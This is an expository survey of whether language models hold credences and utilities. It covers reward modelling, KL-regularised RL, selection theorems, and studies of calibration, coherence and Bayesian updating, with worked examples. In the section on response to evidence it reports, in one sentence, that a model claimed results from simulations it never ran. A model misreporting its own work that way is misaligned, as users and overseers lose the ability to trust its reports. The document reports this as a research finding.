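$$P(\text{answer 1 beats answer 2}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

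Training applies logarithmic loss to the raters' picks, so a perfect learner matches the probability of each pick. If 73 per cent of raters prefer the first answer, its score should be 1 higher than the second's. Training fixes only this difference, so the scores could be 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. The constant added to both scores can also differ from question to question, so a score of 3 for advice about umbrellas and 1 for a cake recipe doesn't mean the advice is better than the recipe. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function also has an arbitrary zero, but it uses the same zero for every outcome.

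The size of the gap between two answers' scores measures how reliably a pool of raters picks one over the other, not how strongly they prefer it. If every rater slightly prefers the first answer, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and if half the raters strongly prefer each answer, it is zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two studies in which annotators agreed with each other 68 and 72 per cent of the time. Because the gaps describe the raters, they leave open whether the assistant later trained on these scores comes to value anything.

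### Reward with a penalty for leaving the original model

The simplest way to use a reward is to maximise its average. As Korbak and colleagues point out, the best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. To prevent this, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The new model $\pi$ should maximise

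$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an identity that proves this in one line. For any $\pi$, the objective equals

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

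The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Its probabilities are the old ones multiplied by an exponential function of the reward, then rescaled.

Suppose the original model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, with rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B, and $\beta = 1$. A keeps its weight of 0.6, and B's becomes $0.4 \times e \approx 1.09$. Dividing by the total of 1.69 gives B a probability of about 0.64. With $\beta = 0.5$, B would get 0.83, and with $\beta = 0.1$, more than 0.999. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a general bound showing that the best option gets nearly all the probability once the reward gap is large relative to $\beta$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to concentrate probability this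 way to the reward term, with the penalty only opposing it.

The 0.64 is the rate at which the trained model should write B, given that the original model wrote B 40 per cent of the time and that B's reward was 1. It is not a forecast, because nothing in the calculation measures how likely B is to be true. It is not a utility either, since it differs from B's reward, and A has a rate of 0.36 despite a reward of 0.

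The final model's probabilities alone don't determine the original model and the reward, much as Ada and Bruno's choices didn't determine their credences. The final model also gives B a probability of 0.64 if the original model gave B 0.8 and the reward for B is −0.79, or if the original model gave B 0.64 and the reward for both answers is zero. In general, any original probabilities $\rho$ that are above zero for every answer produce the same final model $\pi^*$ if the reward is $\beta\log(\pi^*/\rho)$.

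A researcher who also has the original model and knows $\beta$ can do better. Rearranging the solution gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

In the example, B's probability was multiplied by 1.61 and A's by 0.59. The logarithms of these factors differ by 1, which is the original reward gap. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses this equation to train the model on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. But the equation recovers the reward only if training has reached the optimum. The recovered reward is the one the developers supplied, and recovering it doesn't show that the network stores a reward anywhere.

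Korbak and colleagues describe the solution as Bayesian inference, with $\pi_0$ as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same reading to rewards from human raters and from automatic checks of correctness. This is mathematically right, but the result is not a credence about the world, because the prior is a distribution over texts the model might write and the "evidence" is a preference among them.

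Rewarding correct guesses makes a model's output depend on credence again, but in a distorted form. Suppose a correct guess earns a reward of 1 for the coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The average reward is then 0.6 for "heads" and 0.4 for "tails". If the original model guessed evenly, the new model should say "heads" 55 per cent of the time at $\beta=1$ and 88 per cent at $\beta=0.1$. This frequency matches the coin's 60 per cent only at $\beta\approx 0.49$. Recovering the chance of heads from a perfectly trained model's guesses therefore requires knowing $\beta$ and the original model.

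### Whether a text predictor's scores are really utilities

In *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks*, Huang and Yuan (2023) dispute the probabilistic reading even for networks trained only to predict text. They trained a transformer with 60 million parameters to translate English into German and scored the translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Translations sampled from the network's probabilities scored 5.4, and those produced by always taking the most probable next token scored 25.6. A wide search for the most probable whole sentence found more probable translations, but they scored only 8.6. The network gave the empty translation a probability of roughly 1 in 10,000 and gave human translations about 1 in $10^{18}$ on average.

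Huang and Yuan argue that if the network had learned the true probabilities, sampling should produce good translations. Instead, good translations come from taking the top token, which depends only on the order of the network's scores. They propose that these scores, before softmax turns them into probabilities, are an ordinal utility function, meaning a ranking in which the sizes of the gaps carry no information.

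To support this, they compared ordinary training with a different objective: the score of the correct token minus the average score under the network's own output distribution. The gradients of the two objectives differ only by a covariance term. They multiplied this term by factors from −2 to 2, where 0 gives the alternative objective and 1 ordinary training. On two translation tasks and one summarisation task, the learning curves were similar throughout. They also proved that, if the scores can take any values, the alternative objective puts the highest-scoring token that occurs more than 1 point above every token that never occurs.

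That theorem doesn't favour utility over probability as much as it seems to. At the same optimum, Huang and Yuan derive

$$p_a\,(1 + q_a - \bar q) = P_{\text{true}}(a),$$

where $q_a$ is a token's score, $p_a$ its softmax probability and $\bar q$ the average score. Since the left side rises with $q_a$, the scores rank tokens by how probable they are. A probability model would rank them identically. The formula also yields what Huang and Yuan call dual probabilities, and sampling from these raised the English–German score from 5.4 to 20.0. However, the dual probabilities were exactly zero for 2,614 of the 2,737 human translations in the test set, which is a disastrous result for a probability model.

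A less radical explanation of the paradox is that the network is a probability model, but small errors in its probabilities can ruin sampling. If it wrongly gives 3 per cent of its probability to bad tokens at each step, a sampled sentence of 30 tokens avoids them all only 40 per cent of the time, while always choosing the most probable token may avoid them every time. Even if we accept the proposal, an ordinal utility over tokens only ranks them, which is not enough to calculate expected utilities.

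*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) defines a network's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome, because training maximises log-probability. The paper uses this definition to study how several agents could combine into one. This is a modelling choice. As a claim about what networks value, it would imply that a network prefers whatever it considers more likely. A network that gives rain a probability of 0.3 would assign rain a utility of −1.20 and dry weather −0.36, so it would prefer dry weather. The definition could not represent someone who expects rain and hates it. The argument from training also switches what varies, because training adjusts the network's probabilities for a fixed text, whereas a utility function ranks different outcomes for a fixed network.

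### What good performance requires an agent to track

Another line of work starts from performance instead of a loss function. A selection theorem is a proof that any agent that performs well enough across a range of tasks must have a particular internal structure, or at least behavior that carries certain information. The measure of performance is regret, the shortfall from the best possible result.

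Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision without affecting its environment. The environment can change in known ways, and the agent is told about each change. They assume that the agent's utility function is known and that its regret is low under every mixture of a large set of such changes. An example would be a doctor who still makes good decisions after moving to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. They prove that, for almost all environments, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model's errors shrink to zero as the regret does.

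The proof works by finding the points where the decision switches. Take a walker who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds 40 per cent, and suppose a machine will force rain with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is $p$, the walker should switch when

$$\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,p = 0.4.$$

An observer who sees the switch at $\lambda = 1/7$ can solve for $p = 0.3$. This doesn't contradict the result that choices don't determine probabilities, because here the observer already knows the utilities. The observer also learns the true chance of rain, because the assumption of low regret rules out a walker who is badly wrong about it.

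Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the idea to agents that act over many steps. Imagine a robot facing a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of attempts. It must commit in advance to one of two goals, seeing the door open at most $k$ times in ten attempts or more than $k$ times. For $k=2$ the second goal is more likely to succeed (62 per cent), and for $k=3$ the first is (65 per cent). A competent robot's switch between them shows that the chance is near 0.3. If the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to $n$ successive parts, the error in each recovered probability $P$ is at most

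$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the door, with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, this is about 0.07. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception, because they can be optimal without their decisions containing any information about the probabilities.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent has low average regret, and it allows agents that choose at random and see only part of their environment. The conclusion depends on which bets the agent is offered. If it can only bet on whether an event will happen, it should bet "yes" whether the probability is 60 or 90 per cent, so its bets don't reveal the probability. If it can instead choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, its choices do reveal it. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of winning of 5, 15, 25 per cent and so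 on up to 95. An agent facing a 30 per cent chance of rain should prefer the bet on rain to three of the ten, which gives an estimate of 0.3.

Nayebi also proves that low regret requires an agent's memory to distinguish pasts that imply different probabilities, even when the agent's current view is the same. Suppose an agent ends two mornings looking at the same closed curtain, but earlier it saw dark clouds on one, giving an 80 per cent chance of rain, and a clear sky on the other, giving 20 per cent. If its memory is in the same state after both, it must make the same bet on rain, and its regret will average at least 37.5 per cent of the best achievable success rate.

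This conclusion concerns the agent's internal state, but it doesn't establish that the agent has a credence. Simple yes-or-no bets require only one bit of memory, which need not distinguish an 80 per cent chance from a 90 per cent one. Finer bets require finer distinctions, but an agent could preserve them by storing its whole history and not compute a probability until it had to bet. A transformer already preserves these distinctions because it can look back at all the text in its context.

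The theorems about decisions leave a wider gap. A table listing "leave" for every $\lambda$ below 1/7 and "take" for every $\lambda$ above it would satisfy the walker's part of the proof, and an observer could recover 0.3 from the table even though no entry contains that number. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Another version of their result recovers the agent's own model, right or wrong, but it assumes that the agent has one and acts nearly optimally according to it. None of these theorems shows that the agent represents a utility either, because the researcher supplies the goals. A table for a wide range of tasks would be enormous, which makes a compact internal model more plausible in practice, but the proofs don't include this argument about efficiency.

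### Networks that fall short of the optimum

Real networks have limited capacity and imperfect training, so a proper loss guarantees less about them than people often assume. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. In weather terms, suppose half of all days are dry, with instrument readings spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are rainy, with readings spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true chance of rain is 0 below −1, 50 per cent between −1 and 1, and 100 per cent above 1. The best S-curve rises gradually across the middle range, so on some days it forecasts 40 per cent when the true chance is 50. Forecasting 50 per cent every day would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

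A weaker condition than global optimality is enough for calibration. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for adjusting its outputs, such as replacing every 70 per cent with 60 per cent, would lower a strictly proper loss. They suggest that large networks come close because a few extra layers could make such an adjustment, so training should already have found any that helps. The result applies to loss on new data, so older image classifiers that memorised small training sets could have almost no training loss and still be badly calibrated.

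*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from single tokens to the meanings of whole answers. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70 per cent, counting all its wordings, but that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. Making all those wordings less likely would reduce the loss. To do this, the network must adjust the probabilities for its first token, so it needs some estimate of what its answer will be before it starts to write. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the link between calibration and the absence of such improvements. They assume, with partial theoretical support and experimental evidence, that pre-training finds every improvement that is easy to learn. Their argument doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which usually damaged calibration in their tests.

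*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds that some implementations of the KL penalty in the reward objective don't produce the intended gradient, so a model trained with them might not approach the reward-tilted distribution even with unlimited training. Korbak and colleagues also note that average reward rises during training roughly in line with the square root of the divergence from the original model, an empirical pattern that their Bayesian account doesn't explain.

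A perfect score on the training objective would not determine what a network does with inputs that never occur in training. Two networks could give the same outputs on every training text but answer a new question about umbrellas differently, if they computed those outputs in different ways.

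## Testing output probabilities for calibration and coherence

Logarithmic loss rewards accurate probabilities, but limited capacity, post-training and differences between text and the world can all make a network's probabilities less accurate. Researchers test calibration by comparing a model's probabilities with how often it is right, and coherence by comparing the probabilities with each other. Coherence tests do not require known answers, so they work even on questions that nobody can answer yet.

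### Getting a probability out of a language model

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, and a researcher wants to know how confident it is. The researcher can show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and divide the probability of the token "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". This is a one-word version of Hofweber and colleagues' assent ratio. The researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. A third method is to ask the original question many times, have another model group the answers by meaning, and count the answers in each group. If 12 of 16 answers mean Canberra, the sampled confidence is 0.75.

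The three methods can disagree widely. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared them on 1,500 factual questions, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. The token probabilities and stated numbers were almost all near certainty, whether or not the answer was right, while sampled confidence covered the whole range. One measure of how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Sampled confidence scored 0.83 on this measure, token probabilities 0.60 and stated numbers 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The best method differs in other comparisons. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that confidence expressed in words was more reliable than either token probabilities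 or stated numbers.

Treating any of these as the model's credence requires an assumption. A stated number is a credence only if the model can assess its own answer and reports that assessment honestly. Sampled confidence is a credence only if the spread of answers matches the model's uncertainty, which Matta and colleagues call sampling faithfulness. This assumption fails for the model that learned to always answer "heads" for the 60 per cent coin, since its sampled confidence is 1 whatever its credence. A bad test result may therefore come from the method of measuring credences rather than from the credences themselves.

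### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert c_b - a_b\rvert.$$

Here group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, $c_b$ is the average confidence in that group, and $a_b$ is the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.05.

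A forecaster can score perfectly on this measure without knowing anything about individual cases. Since 140 of the 200 answers are right, a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.7 would have an error of zero. A forecaster who predicted a 30 per cent chance of rain every day would also have an error of zero in a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days.

The Brier score penalises this kind of ignorance. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If all the answers in a group have the same confidence, it splits into three parts:

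$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(c_b-a_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(a_b-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is a squared version of the calibration error. Resolution measures how much the groups differ in accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on $\bar a$, the share of all answers that are right. Lower Brier scores are better, so resolution has a minus sign.

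| | Confidence of 0.9 or 0.6 | Always 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.05 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0.005 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.010 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.210 |

The first model is worse calibrated but has the better Brier score, because its confidence carries some information about which answers are right.

Calibration also depends on the set of questions. A constant confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated over all 200 answers, but it is 0.1 too low for the first hundred and 0.1 too high for the second. Matta and colleagues give the more extreme example of the questions a model gets wrong, where any confidence above zero is too high. But no forecaster could pass a test on questions chosen after seeing the outcomes, so dividing questions by topic or difficulty is a fairer test.

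### Calibration before and after post-training

In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the large image classifiers of the time were overconfident, while smaller and older networks were not. They removed most of the calibration error by dividing each network's scores by a single constant before the softmax. This changes the predicted probabilities but not the predicted class.

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pre-trained language models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions. According to Matta and colleagues, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that reinforcement learning from human feedback worsened the pre-trained model's calibration.

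Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether calibration extends from multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer, to the meanings of open-ended answers. In more than 650 experiments, they drew 50 answers to each trivia or mathematics question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, grouped the answers by meaning, and checked how often the most common one was right. Nearly all pre-trained models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or a sentence, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well.

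Each prompt began with five example questions and answers, which affects how widely the result applies. After a run of correct answers, another correct answer is the most likely text to follow, so the probability of writing "Canberra" is close to the probability that Canberra is right. In other kinds of text, the two probabilities can differ, as in the green bananas example.

Post-trained models were often overconfident, but the training objective seems to matter more than post-training itself. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The pre-trained version and one also trained on example answers, both trained with logarithmic loss, were better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences between answers.

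Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration. On school mathematics, pre-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up far less than 100 per cent of the samples. A plausible reason is that a mistake in reasoning can change the answer in one sample without making the most common answer less reliable. If so, confidence estimated from samples partly measures how often the model makes such mistakes.

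Benchmarks may encourage overconfidence too. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of them award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10 per cent sure of an answer then scores better on average by guessing, so training or selecting models for high scores favours guessing over admitting ignorance.

### Calibration in recent models

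In 2026, the same model could be badly calibrated on one task and almost perfectly calibrated on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as agents answering questions from evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90 per cent confidence in 123 answers. Its average confidence in them was 98.5 per cent, but only 83 per cent were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

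The same two models did well at spotting AI-generated portraits. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points too low. Most models tested a month earlier were overconfident, by up to 29 points. A small gap between averages can hide overconfidence on some portraits and underconfidence on others. But Brier scores also improved, from 0.098 for the best earlier model to 0.070 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.073 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

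A model can be good at a task but poorly calibrated on it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that no model was well calibrated on logic proofs. The three best-calibrated models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average calibration errors of 0.12 or 0.13. Gemini 3, which was second best at the proofs, had an error of 0.27.

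Longer reasoning has had mixed effects. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to about 0.12 at standard and high effort. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they solved a problem. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.34 before to 0.47 after, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. Writing out an argument apparently made the model surer of its answer without giving it better grounds for confidence.

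Models can also be underconfident. On questions that *ConfidenceBench* classes as unknowable, strong models reported 25 per cent confidence, the level that stood for "I don't know", although their guesses were right far more than 25 per cent of the time.

### Measuring incoherence

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who bets at incoherent probabilities is open to a Dutch book, a collection of bets that loses money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives an example in which exactly one of two events will happen and an agent assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. If the agent buys a ticket on each event at those prices, and the winning ticket pays 1, it spends 1.10 and gets back 1.

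In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure incoherence by the largest profit per unit staked that someone betting against the model could guarantee. They asked models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two combined. Buying a third of a ticket on each narrow range and selling a third of one on the wide range guarantees a profit of 0.0111. The smallest correction that would make the forecasts consistent is also 0.0111, added to each of the two lower probabilities and subtracted from the highest.

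Across 15 models, the guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a roughly hundredfold difference. Their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but Brier scores alone would not have shown how much the models differed in coherence.

Coherent probabilities are not necessarily informative, however. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 openly released models that return probabilities for yes-or-no questions and other fixed sets of answers. The best model scored 83.9 out of 100 for coherence. Like the forecaster who always says 30 per cent, a reference program ignored its input and gave every option the same probability, yet it scored 89.4.

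### Complements, conjunctions and implication

The simplest law is that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation must add up to 1. The models in *JevBench* did worst on this law. None passed more than 32.5 per cent of the tests, even though any total between 0.95 and 1.05 counted as a pass. The average pass rate was 7 per cent when the negated version asked whether it was false that the answer to a question was yes. Some of these failures may come from misreading the question. A model that overlooks the words "is it false" will give both versions the same probability, say 0.8, and the total of 1.6 then reflects poor handling of negation more than conflicting beliefs.

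Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' judgments obey laws that combine several probabilities. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models separately for each probability involving 24 pairs of events, half of them about English weather. For example, the probability of rain plus the probability of cold without rain should equal the probability of rain or cold. On average, the models' answers for the first two added up to more than their answer for the third. The deviations were smaller in the larger models, but none was fully coherent.

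One explanation is that the models' answers come from coherent credences but are drawn towards 0.5. Zhu and Griffiths favour the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement in which a person draws $N$ mental samples and combines them with a prior of strength $\beta$. If the underlying credence is $\theta$, the average answer is

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

With $N=8$ and $\beta=1$, credences of 0.3 for rain, 0.4 for cold without rain and 0.7 for either become answers of 0.34, 0.42 and 0.66. The first two answers add up to 0.76, which is 0.10 more than the third, although the underlying credences were coherent. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory based on random noise also fits the pattern, and that someone who always answered 0.5 would show similar deviations. So the pattern is compatible with coherent credences but isn't evidence for them. This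 shift towards 0.5 also couldn't explain the failures on complements in *JevBench*, because it raises 0.3 and lowers 0.7 by the same amount, so they still add up to 1.

Models have become better at judging the probability of conjunctions. Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone, and *OptimismBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never broke this rule in English. The same models failed about 30 per cent of tests in which a larger dose of some cause should have made its effect more likely. Those tests rely on an assumption about the world as well as on probability theory, but such frequent reversals are hard to reconcile with stable credences.

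CoherenceBench, a set of tests by Matta and colleagues, tests implication with two-step questions, such as "In which country was this film's director born?" An easier version names the director, leaving only the second step. Anyone who can do both steps can do the second alone, so Matta and colleagues require confidence to be at least as high on the easier version. The Qwen model's sampled confidence was lower on the easier version in 31 per cent of cases. In smaller samples from five other models, the rate ranged from 14 to 40 per cent. Stated numbers and token probabilities broke this requirement much less often, but only because nearly all of them were close to 1.

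The requirement is not strictly a law of probability, because naming the director also supplies information. Imagine a model that is undecided between two directors. It is certain that the first was born in France and gives a 60 per cent chance that the second was. Its credence that the director was born in France should be

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8.$$

If the question reveals that the director is the second one, this credence should fall to 0.6. The 31 per cent may therefore include some reasonable changes of confidence and, as Matta and colleagues note, failures of sampling faithfulness.

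They argue that better calibration doesn't repair these problems, and their comparisons partly support this. A Llama model given extra reinforcement learning from human feedback had a lower calibration error than the original (0.325 instead of 0.365). But it did 15 per cent worse on a related test, which checks whether a model's confidence in a two-step question equals the product of its confidences in the steps. When they told a different Llama model to think step by step, its calibration error fell by 22 per cent and its deviation on the product test by 41 per cent. Calibration and coherence can therefore also improve together, although this model remained almost as sensitive to paraphrase as before.

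### Coherence within and between conversations

The calculation about the two directors uses the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests this law directly. A typical prompt describes the track record of a news source that may be careful or careless. In separate conversations, Potash asks how likely a report is to be true, how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the report is to be true if the source is careful and if it is careless. The first answer should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the probability of each kind of source.

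GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points of this on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least coherent of the seven models, with a discrepancy equivalent to about nine points for probabilities near 50 per cent. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate persistent inconsistency from variation due to wording. GLM 5.3's discrepancies mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average discrepancy was the same size but persisted across wordings. In every model, larger discrepancies went with larger errors, partly because two conflicting estimates of the same probability can't both be right.

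Filbry and colleagues also asked related questions in separate conversations, but about future events, such as a film's eventual review score. For almost every combination of model and law they tested, more than half of the sets of answers were incoherent. When they asked all the related questions in one conversation, the rate of incoherence fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for a Gemma 4 model. Andrews and Sarkar found a similar effect with GPT-OSS-120B, whose incoherence nearly vanished when one prompt contained all 14 questions about a stock.

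Filbry and colleagues infer that the models have learned the rules of probability but lack a persistent representation shared between conversations. This fits the results, because a model with its earlier answers in context can produce a new one that agrees with them. Coherence within one conversation is therefore weak evidence of a credence that existed before the questions. The best models Potash tested were coherent across separate conversations, but every prompt contained the records needed to work out the answer. A model can give consistent answers by doing the same calculation correctly each time, without storing a credence about the source.

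Whether disagreement between conversations counts as incoherence depends on what the believer is. If the believer is the model together with everything in its context, each conversation involves a different believer, and two of them can reasonably disagree when one has relevant evidence that the other lacks. Irrelevant details don't justify disagreement, however. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became significantly less coherent when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent. Across five repetitions of the same prompt, 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical, so randomness wasn't the main reason for its incoherence.

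### Response to evidence

Coherent credences should also change correctly when evidence arrives, as Ada's credence in rain did when she saw clouds. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested weaker requirements from Bayesian epistemology: supporting evidence should raise confidence, contrary evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged.

On science questions, supporting passages raised GPT-4o's average stated confidence from 0.925 to 0.986 and its accuracy from 73 to 92 per cent. Irrelevant passages, which should have had no effect, reduced its confidence to 0.861 and GPT-3.5's from 0.851 to 0.714. Contrary passages significantly lowered the stated confidence of GPT-4o but not of GPT-3.5. When a passage gave the right answer based on guesswork or vague memory, both models became more accurate without becoming significantly more confident.

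These results are hard to interpret because Bayes' rule concerns the probability of a fixed hypothesis, whereas Kim and colleagues measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, which could change with the passage. In one of their illustrations, an irrelevant passage about a flat tyre leads a model to answer "tire" to a question about animal cells, with a confidence of 0.1. Low confidence in this new answer doesn't show that the model has lowered its credence in the old one.

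*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) proposes a test that avoids this problem by fixing two hypotheses, $c_1$ and $c_2$. After evidence $x$, the logarithm of their odds should change by

$$\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}.$$

The test takes all these probabilities from the model and calculates the correlation between the expected and actual changes. A perfect correlation shows that the changes are proportional, but not that they are the right size. A model whose probabilities always changed half as much as they should would still score 1.

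Tests with a known right answer can check the size as well. Filbry and colleagues invented classes of protein and laboratory experiments, gave models all the relevant probabilities, and compared their answers with the exact results. Models that had to answer immediately drifted far from the correct probabilities after a few experiments. Recent models came very close to them with reasoning switched on. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this requirement but reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could execute code, it wrote a suitable program and matched the correct answers closely.

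*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit with small tables of past cases. Several frontier models stated the right probability when cases had at most one feature, but errors appeared when cases had three or five. The errors shrank when the answers were scored against a different rule that also fitted the data, so the models may have been making a different assumption about the pattern instead of updating badly. In all these tests, the evidence was in the prompt and a reasoning model could write out the calculation. The results therefore show that recent models can work out probabilities correctly, but not that they already have credences about the world.

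### How much human incoherence excuses

Human probability judgements are incoherent too. People often rate a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts, and Zhu and Griffiths found that language models' judgements deviate from probability theory in the same pattern as people's. We still describe people as fairly confident that it will rain, so incoherence alone can't show that a language model has no degrees of belief.

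But the resemblance to human judgements doesn't show that a model represents probabilities either. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the shared pattern comes from learning to predict the next word, which they connect with implicit Bayesian inference. Another possibility is that the models learned to imitate human judgements, including the errors. All four models learned from text that people wrote, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. For people, we also have evidence besides the numbers they state, because someone who expects rain will pack an umbrella and perhaps cancel a picnic.

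The comparison is more useful for deciding how precisely to attribute credence. Few people have opinions about rain definite enough to distinguish 0.30 from 0.33, and for some models the range of uncertainty is much wider. Matta and colleagues found that paraphrasing a question changed the Qwen model's sampled confidence by an average of 0.16. If a model's answers imply 0.30 in one wording and 0.46 in another, we could at most attribute to it a credence somewhere around that range.

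## Testing whether reported beliefs explain decisions

A language model's decisions can be evidence about its forecasts, just as carrying an umbrella is evidence that a person expects rain. The usual method is to ask a model for a probability in one conversation, ask it for a decision about the same case in another, and compare the two. This comparison doesn't test calibration, because a model can act consistently on a belief that is badly wrong.

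### Two conditions on a reported probability

Yamin and colleagues propose that a reported probability can be the belief behind a decision only if it is sufficient and guides action. A report is sufficient if, once we know it, learning the model's action doesn't help us predict the truth. Suppose a model reports a 0.3 chance of heart disease for each of 300 patients, and in separate conversations diagnoses the disease in 100 of them. Of those 100, 50 are ill, compared with 40 of the other 200. The report is perfectly calibrated, since 90 of the 300 are ill. But it isn't sufficient, because the rate of illness is 50 per cent among the diagnosed patients and 20 per cent among the rest, so the report must leave out something that influenced the decisions.

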